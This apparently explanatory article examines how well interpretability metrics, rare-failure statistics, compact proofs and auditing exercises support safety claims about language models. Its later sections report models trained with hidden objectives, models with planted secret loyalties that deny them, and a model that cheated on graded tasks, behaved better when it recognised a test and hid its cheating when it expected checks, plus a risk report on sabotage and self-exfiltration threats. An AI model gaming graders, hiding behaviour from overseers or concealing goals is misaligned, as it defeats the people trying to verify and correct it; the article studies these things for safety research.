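The accuracy results for images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model only 7%. Anani and colleagues test each category's circuit only on pictures of that category, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails may also be a useful classifier, but it doesn't faithfully describe what the model does with those photographs.

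Certification also leaves most of Mahale's seven choices open. It protects against changes to the examples, but using the same random sample of prompts reduced Mahale's flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Two analysts using different kinds of ablation or different metrics could each certify a circuit and still make contradictory claims. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour.

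### A quarter of the prompts

For larger models, researchers have reported the percentage of prompts on which their method gave them insight. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. The researchers wrote that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried".

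This figure is a share of the prompts tried, whereas the 87% for the IOI circuit is a share of a logit difference. Anthropic's researchers chose the prompts and judged which graphs were satisfying. They say their figure is hard to quantify precisely, and they don't present the prompts as a random sample of what people ask the model.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that even their successful case studies cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. To draw the graphs in these studies, they replace the model's neurons with 30 million features, add terms for the resulting errors, and take the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In the first example, the graph shows that the model identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas before it outputs the state capital, Austin. The researchers checked this by replacing the features for Texas with those for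 California, and the model output "Sacramento".

That experiment supports the explanation of the Dallas prompt regardless of what share of graphs are satisfying. Lindsey and colleagues are much more cautious about safety audits. They think their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Someone outside the team could make the quarter figure easier to interpret by drawing prompts at random from ordinary use and asking people who didn't build the graphs to predict the effects of changing certain features. The percentage of correct predictions wouldn't depend on whether the researchers found an explanation satisfying, though it would still vary with the prompts and the changes the testers chose.

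## Statistics that bound rare failures and undiscovered features

A safety argument needs a limit on how often a model does something dangerous, and a claim that sets such a limit has to state:

- the failure, defined well enough that people can agree whether an output counts
- the population of inputs that the claim covers
- the highest failure rate that the operator will tolerate
- the confidence that the true rate is lower
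- what happens with inputs outside that population

A company might claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million of its customers' questions in English will lead its chatbot to give instructions for making a nerve agent. It might add that the chatbot refuses questions in other languages because nobody has tested it on them. Someone could check this claim and find it false. "We have labelled 70% of the neurons" includes no behaviour, failure rate, confidence level, set of inputs, or description of how the model handles inputs outside that set.

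Defining the failure often requires its own cutoff. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a judge model gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and an answer counts as harmful at 0.75 or above. Judges also make mistakes. If a judge flags only 90% of harmful answers, the true failure rate is about 11% higher than the measured rate.

### The rule of three

Plain testing can support a claim of this kind without any understanding of the model. Suppose each use of a model has a probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

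(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
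| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column shows the worst case that the test can't rule out, and the true number may be zero. But even a test of 3 million prompts with no failures can't rule out a thousand failures in a billion uses. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 4.7 million prompts.

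We can also estimate how long a clean record is likely to last. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean trials there is about a 50% chance that the next n will also be clean, but only about a 0.1% chance that the next 1,000 × n uses will all be. This starting assumption is crude. A good reason to think that a model can't fail in a certain way would justify more optimism, and interpretability could supply one.

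Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined how anyone could show that software almost never fails. It responded to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail with a probability below one in a billion per hour, according to the 20-year retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce the time to about 342 years.

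Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than a long test without failures. Engineers can extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts, or point to good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one of them does, but they concluded that those claims still fell far short of what was needed and that no solution existed at the time. A language model is easier to test than an aircraft because many copies can answer prompts at once, but harder because its users can type anything.

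### When a clean test misleads

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 10 million test inputs. A test of 3 million trials has a 74% chance of missing it. If that kind of input later makes up one in 1,000 real uses, a billion uses will produce a million failures, a thousand times the worst case in the table.

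A small change in wording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimated that Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance was 19% for the worst of 25 versions.

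A failure rate is an average over inputs, so it doesn't bound how often an attacker will succeed. If exactly one prompt in a million makes a model fail, someone who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others. To bound an attacker's success rate, researchers would have to sample from a population of attacks, and they can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand slight variations on 300 questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated questions, for the same reason that several intervals from one feature counted for less than the same number of intervals from different features.

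The most troubling case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because then no number of clean trials gives any information about real use. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) suggests testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. Some of those inputs would look like real use to the model, so a model that would misbehave on them would have a failure rate slightly above zero. Failure would have to be defined so strictly that no model could fail by accident. The problem would then become one of estimating very small probabilities, which ordinary sampling can't do.

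### 10,000 unlabelled features

Suppose a laboratory has labelled 99.9% of the 10 million features in a dictionary. That leaves 10,000 unlabelled features, and the percentage doesn't show how often they are active. If 100 features are active on each token and all features are equally common, nearly one token in ten activates at least one unlabelled feature. If each unlabelled feature is active on only one token in a billion, the share is one token in 100,000.

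Now suppose that 20 of the 10 million features contribute to a dangerous behaviour. If the missing labels were spread at random, there would be a 98% chance that all 20 had labels. But features that are rarely active are harder to label, because there are fewer examples to learn from, and a dangerous behaviour that seldom occurs may well depend on such features. All 20 could be among the 10,000. (Even if all 20 have labels, the labels might not help anyone notice the danger, which researchers can check by planting faults in a model.)

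Random sampling can bound the number of dangerous features. Suppose researchers thoroughly study 3,000 features chosen at random from a dictionary of about 10 million and find that none contributes to a dangerous behaviour. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the features do, which still allows almost 10,000 dangerous features. For the same confidence that there are fewer than ten, the researchers would have to study about 2.6 million features, and for the same confidence that there are none, they would have to study 95% of the dictionary. These figures assume that the researchers recognise every dangerous feature they study. They also don't limit how often the model fails, because a single feature could cause one failure a year or a thousand a day.

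### Good-Turing and the unseen

A dictionary may also lack features that the model uses. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how much of a forest's wildlife they have yet to see. One tool for this is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a naturalist catches 20 butterflies: eight of one species, five of another, three of a third, and one each of four more. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

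The estimate comes from setting aside each of the 20 butterflies in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other 19. It doesn't for the four single specimens, which are 4 cases out of 20. The estimate doesn't show how many species are missing, because the 20% could come from ten species that each make up 2% of the butterflies or from 2,000 that each make up 0.01%.

Researchers could apply this to a model by running text through it, recording each time a feature is active, and counting the features that were active only once. This would estimate how much of the model's future feature activity will come from features they haven't yet seen. But features don't meet several of the assumptions behind the estimate.

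The Good-Turing estimate requires independent observations, but tokens in the same document aren't independent. Suppose researchers read 100 documents, each on a different rare topic, and each topic has a feature that is active on five tokens in its document. No feature is active exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though every document so far has been on a new topic. Counting each feature at most once per document gives 100 features seen once in 100 documents, for an estimate of 100%, which is much closer to the truth.

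The estimate also depends on being able to tell whether two observations belong to the same kind. Biologists mostly agree on how to separate butterfly species, but the boundaries between features are less settled. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, and two training runs can produce different directions from the same data. The estimate could therefore rise because researchers trained a larger dictionary, even if the model hadn't changed.

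A more basic obstacle is that a sparse autoencoder can't reveal a feature that isn't in its dictionary. A butterfly collector can see that a new species is unfamiliar. But if the model uses a concept that the dictionary lacks, the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or gets mixed into the activity of other features, and nobody records it as new. The Good-Turing estimate can therefore apply to dictionary features that haven't been active yet, but not to features missing from the dictionary.

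Even without these problems, the unseen share weights each item by how often it occurs, so a feature active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to it, just as a rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the average loss.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton built a test for methods of estimating very small failure rates. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial populations of inputs, such as random fragments of Python code that end with a colon. They counted a failure whenever the model's top prediction was one particular token, as a harmless stand-in for real failures. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each population. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to the compute needed for 65,536 runs of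 the model. With that much compute, ordinary sampling would find less than one example on average of even the most common of these tokens.

One kind of method, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered population q in which the failure is more common, and corrects for the change:

estimated failure rate = average of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] over the samples, counting 0 when there is no failure

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the original and the altered population. Suppose a model fails whenever its input ends with a certain word, which normally happens once in a million inputs. Researchers draw 1,000 inputs from an altered population in which 10% of inputs end with that word, and about 100 of them fail. Each failure counts as 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.00001. The 100 failures add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million.

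This works only if the researchers can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input with a chosen output. Anyone who understands what the model does can still estimate the probability of a particular output by treating the outputs as random.

They therefore also tried methods that don't need an example of the failure. The best one records the model's last activations before the output for a sample of inputs and splits each activation into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches did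 better than ordinary sampling.

A search that fails can produce an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety assessment. The score that Wu and Hilton used can't handle a zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those answers in practice. They designed a score that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

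They also tested a method that breaks a rare event into stages, each requiring the target token to come closer to being the top prediction. If one activation in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion. After each stage, the method keeps the activations that pass and makes slightly altered copies of them before moving on to the next.

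On the same small models, this method was generally less biased than the older one that recombines activations, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimates. The older one scored better when the penalty was severe, because most of its errors were overestimates. An operator who wants to avoid approving a dangerous model might reasonably prefer it, though an estimate that is always far too high would also block safe models.

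Parulekar and Liu don't treat their estimates as certified bounds. Their method relies on an assumption about how activations vary, and it may reach activations that no real text produces. Such estimates are also hard to check. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples, so the sampled value used as the ground truth has a standard error of about 48%. All these results come from models with at most four layers, inputs with independent tokens, and single-token failures, whereas dangerous behaviour in practice would usually take many tokens.

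### Rare answers from chat models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a chat model's complete, randomly sampled answers to a fixed question are harmful. The study first tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. The table shows the share of questions that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers per question |
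|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these models would look very safe if tested with one answer per question. By the rule of three, even a question that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts could have a failure rate of up to 0.03%.

To reduce the number of samples, the researchers built an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a direction that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and corrected the count using the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

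The paper also gives much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, but these are harder to trust. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per question and left out questions where none of those samples was harmful, so it supports the method for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000, but not far below that. The method also needs access to the model's internal activations. It could give an underestimate if the unsafe version of the model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer.

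Jones and colleagues predict how likely the worst of many untested questions is to produce the behaviour. They estimate each test question's probability p of producing it and convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest questions, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Forecasts about misuse that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. About a third of all forecasts of the riskiest question were too low. The largest simulated deployments had 1,000 times as many questions as the test, and the test and deployment questions always came from the same population. Such a forecast can warn a developer that a test was too small, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the risk, and it may not hold if what people ask changes.

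### From an explanation to a proof

A proof can use what researchers have learned about a model's mechanism to guarantee a limit on how often the model fails. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. With only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, they could run each model on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Running every input proves the exact accuracy, but it quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. A good explanation of the mechanism should allow the same kind of guarantee with less computation.

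Each model has one layer with one attention head, and the researchers found the same mechanism in all of them. The head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number just below it, so the largest of the four gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a model's weights, and proved that the true accuracy can't be lower. One program uses only the fact that the calculation splits into separate paths. It checks inputs with at most three different numbers, because a model that gets these right must also get the related, more complicated inputs right. Other programs use more of the explanation. Whenever they replace part of the model with a simpler approximation, they have to assume the worst possible error.

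The table gives averages for some of the 102 proof strategies. The last column is the approximate number of arithmetic operations, which serves as the proof's length.

| Proof | Proved minimum accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the model into paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the explanation of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |
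| Approximate two parts of the model, with crude error limits | 0.0003% | 4 million |

An explanation can be graded in two ways, because a better one should allow either a shorter proof of the same accuracy or a higher proved accuracy for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Gross and colleagues found some support for the link between better explanations and higher proved accuracy. Some of their proofs replace the attention calculation with a simple rule based on the size of each number, and these proofs gave higher bounds for models that follow the rule more closely. For one type of proof, how closely a model followed the rule accounted for 41% of the variation in bounds between models.

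The 95.3% is an assurance claim, unlike a percentage of labelled features. The failure is a wrong maximum, the population is all sequences of four numbers with equal probability, and there is no statistical uncertainty. But the bound is weak. It allows an error rate of up to 4.7%. The rule of three gives the same limit after only 64 trials without a failure, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty. Up to about 790,000 inputs could still be wrong, and an attacker could look for them.

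### Errors that add up

The main obstacle to larger proofs is that small errors can accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became useless. Many errors cancel out in a real network, but a proof has to include the reason they do, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation.

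*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how one could build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses the same features to reconstruct several layers at once. The error after each layer can be no larger than

K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single layer.

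Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because a simple proof treats features separately. In ordinary crosscoders trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. The researchers added a training penalty that concentrates the input on one feature. When they kept only the strongest feature for each neuron in one layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the loss it recovered with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. So it's possible to train a crosscoder that makes proofs easier, but the bounds are still useless for the whole model and are meaningful only within a single layer of neurons.

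According to the same paper, an earlier study of networks that learn group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This supports grading explanations by their proofs, but those networks are also small and perform an exact mathematical task. For a chatbot, someone would also have to formally define a harmful answer and the population of prompts. Wu and Hilton point out that formal definitions can be broader than they sound. For example, "writes buggy code" could be defined as the event that GPT-4 labels the code as buggy. A proof based on that definition would repeat GPT-4's labeling mistakes.

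### Giving up the worst case

If worst-case errors make proofs useless, one alternative is to estimate the network's typical behavior, without a guarantee. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks without attention. The method starts with a description of the distribution of inputs, including its average, its spread and finer details of its shape. It then uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network.

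They tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, where the rare event was an output above a fixed level. With about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Ordinary sampling with the same compute would usually find no examples. The method still beat the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

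However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. The calculation relies on the predictable statistical properties of random weights and doesn't account for the structure that training adds. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with real inputs whose distribution nobody can write as a formula. They conjecture that a calculation based on a network's mechanism can always do at least as well as sampling, but only if the person doing it also knows how training produced the weights.

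## Whether interpretability scores predict finding real faults

Nobody can yet prove much about a large chatbot, and sampling often misses very rare failures, so an auditor must use less rigorous tools. An interpretability score would help the auditor choose among these tools if the higher-scoring ones found or fixed more faults. Psychologists call this property of a score validity. A hiring test that gives the same person the same result every time is still useless if it doesn't predict who will do the job well.

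*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a label for a neuron can score well without showing whether the model has a fault. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine "el doctor", and one neuron seems to control the choice. Suppose that in the test sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" then fit the neuron equally well, so any score based on those sentences will be the same for both. If the right label is "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a fault. If it is "male", the neuron is working as it should. To tell which label is right, researchers have to test sentences about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men.

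### Whether clearer features steer better

Steering is one practical use for features. To make a model talk about cake, researchers add the direction of its "cake" feature to the model's activations while it writes:

new activations = x + α × m × d

where x is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction, m is a typical size for that feature (such as its maximum activation), and α sets the strength. If a feature really represents what its label describes, one might expect this to work well.

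In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering a model's answers. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 on each of three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with an automated detection score. To measure steering, they had another model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0.

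They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is easy to interpret when there are no ties:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ all pairs

Across the 4,005 pairs formed by the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means the SAE with the more interpretable features also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

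The link also depends on how many features are active on each token. Every row below the first covers 15 SAEs.

| SAEs compared | τ | Pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 65% |
| About 50 active features | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

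Only the sparsest of the six groups of SAEs has a statistically significant result, so the decline down the table is suggestive at best. The six results average 0.17, and the confidence interval for that average includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity, if sparser SAEs are easier to describe and better for steering.

Many features barely affect the output, even if their descriptions are clear. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing features this way improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best existing selection method. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may exaggerate the improvement. After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

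A correlation of zero among the best features means that someone who wants to change a model's behaviour would do better to measure a feature's effect on the output than to look at how well the feature can be described. It doesn't make interpretability worthless, since a narrow range of steering results leaves less for any score to predict. The study compared averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a feature that scores 0.9 steers better than one in the same SAE that scores 0.6.

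Steering can fail even with a well-chosen feature. Lee and colleagues list three common problems: a feature affects several behaviours at once, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or several features seem to control the same behaviour and it is unclear which one does. They mention a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat data, which did not carry over to ordinary web text. An interpretability score measured on the chat data would not have predicted this failure.

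### Features against simple probes

An auditor usually needs to detect a problem before fixing it, and for detection there is a cheap rival to the SAE. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train directly on a model's activations, using examples that people have already labelled. It calculates

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

where each x is one of the layer's activations and the weights w and the constant c come from training. If the total is above zero, the probe answers "yes", for example that a user has harmful intentions. The total has no explanation attached, and the probe doesn't need one to work.

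Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes of this kind with classifiers built on SAE features. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and four conditions that make learning harder: few examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. These conditions should favour SAEs, because if a feature already matches the concept, a classifier needs only a few examples to find it.

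SAEs did beat standard methods on some tasks. But when the researchers chose the most promising method for each task, adding SAE classifiers to the standard options didn't consistently improve results. They also found that simple methods could spot bad labels and misleading patterns in datasets about as well as SAEs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to safety in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds. Classifiers using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Those combining about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on new kinds of prompts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed roughly half the gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority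 but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

Like random baselines, these comparisons show what a much simpler method can achieve. They are evidence against using SAE features to detect a known problem. They are weaker evidence about unknown problems, because a probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a fault they haven't thought of. In principle, someone could browse a dictionary of features and find a fault they weren't looking for. The best way to test that is to give auditors a model with a fault and not tell them what the fault is.

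### Three teams out of four

An auditor who looks for natural faults and finds none may have missed one, or there may have been none to find. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting a fault. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' answers with the planted fault.

Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, which scores their answers during training and can have biases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then audited the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data, and three of them found the hidden objective.

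This is real evidence that people can discover a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. But 3 out of 4 is a small sample. To find the 95% confidence interval, let p be the chance that a team succeeds. The lower limit is the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 19%.

The upper limit is the value at which at least one failure would happen only 2.5% of the time:

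1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 99%.

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. If 30 of 40 teams had succeeded, the interval would be about 59% to 87%. Even with 40 teams, we wouldn't know how well audits work on other faults, because every team would have examined the same model.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and orders one audit. If the model has no hidden objective, the audit finds nothing 90% of the time.

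| Chance that the audit finds a real hidden objective | Chance that the model has one after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 19% | 9.1% |
| 75% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

At the bottom of the interval, a clean audit hardly changes anything. At the top, it reduces the chance to about one in 800.

The false-alarm rate also matters, and an exercise with a single faulty model can't measure it. An auditor who reports a hidden objective in every model would have a perfect detection rate. With the example's 10% false-alarm rate and a 75% detection rate, more than half of all alarms would be false.

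The auditing game also can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. To measure the value of SAEs, the organisers would have had to give them to some teams and withhold them from otherwise similar teams.

### Larger sets of planted faults

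*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, makes such comparisons possible. It contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, which the models don't admit to when asked. The auditor is an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and change only the agent's tools.

Interpretability tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that need only the model's inputs and outputs, especially ones that use another language model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that did well when tested alone didn't improve the agent's results. This is direct evidence against judging a tool by its own score, since the agent can fail to use the right clue even when a tool produces it.

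The detection rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of it. The overall detection rate therefore depends partly on the mix of models in the set, just as a percentage of interpretable neurons depends on the mix of layers. As with the original game, a set that contains only faulty models can't be used to measure false alarms unless clean models are added.

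### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually add it through brief extra training on data about one subject, so it may leave a more concentrated trace in the model. The training data can also reveal the fault, as they did in the auditing game. When a fault arises by accident from training on trillions of words, there may be no documents that reveal it.

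There is also reason to expect the opposite, because researchers often train the model to hide the planted fault, and models have had no such training for most natural faults. Lee and colleagues describe a natural fault that was fairly easy to expose. Some language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, because they had picked up on patterns in how people wrote the test questions. Researchers found this by removing a sentence and checking the answers, without looking inside the models.

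A more realistic approach is to deliberately introduce a cause and see which faults result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores from whatever grades its work. The resulting model cheated in ways that went beyond its training. When the setup presented a coding task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that this was the behavior the test was meant to reward. When it expected someone to check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. It still looked well behaved in situations without anything resembling a grader.

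An audit that used only obvious tests, or only tasks without a grader, could have missed this model's faults. Internal evidence could be particularly valuable here if researchers can use it to detect that a model thinks it is being tested. But Anthropic chose what caused these faults, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces the same combination of habits.

### What code coverage certifies

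Software engineers have for decades used a similar percentage called code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during its tests. If coverage is 80%, the tests can't have caught a fault whose effects appear only when the other 20% runs. Coverage gives much less information about faults in the code that did run.

Suppose a program for splitting a restaurant bill has only one line, which divides the total by the number of people. A test with a bill of 100 and four people runs that line and gets 25, so coverage is 100%, but the program still crashes if somebody enters zero people.

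In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests catches. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, measured the coverage of each set, and counted how many planted faults it caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which also measure how well the tests exercise the conditions that decide what code runs, weren't better predictors.

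Adding tests could raise both coverage and fault detection, just as sparsity may affect both measures in the comparison of 90 SAEs. Much of the apparent link between coverage and fault detection disappeared once the researchers held the number of tests constant. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding parts of a program that need more testing, but is a poor target for test quality. Similarly, a list of unexamined features could help show where a model needs more study, even if the percentage of features examined predicts little.

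Code coverage has some advantages over a percentage of interpretable features. Running the same tests on the same program normally gives the same coverage, and everyone can see which lines exist. Deciding whether a line ran also requires no cutoff.

Software engineers have checked their planted faults against real ones, too. The faults in the coverage study were mutants, which are small automatic changes to code, such as replacing a plus with a minus. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just and colleagues collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the real fault also caught mutants that earlier tests had missed. Tests that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even when coverage was the same. Auditors of language models would need a similar collection of real faults,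 with known causes, before they could rely on a detection rate from planted ones.

### What METR accepted and rejected

Without such a collection, Anthropic had to decide how much risk its most capable models posed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the period up to 15 July. The first part assesses whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research, copying themselves out of the company's control, or undermining decisions within governments. The two main models it assesses are Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2.

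The argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known problems, unknown problems that would show up across a wide range of inputs, and unknown problems that appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is

chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

This structure shows where each piece of evidence belongs. It also lets Anthropic accept that its models are misaligned in some ways and still argue that the risk is low, because the expected harm is small or someone would probably stop it.

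Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, the lack of evidence for a serious hidden problem is good evidence that there isn't one. As with a clean audit, the strength of this inference depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice a problem.

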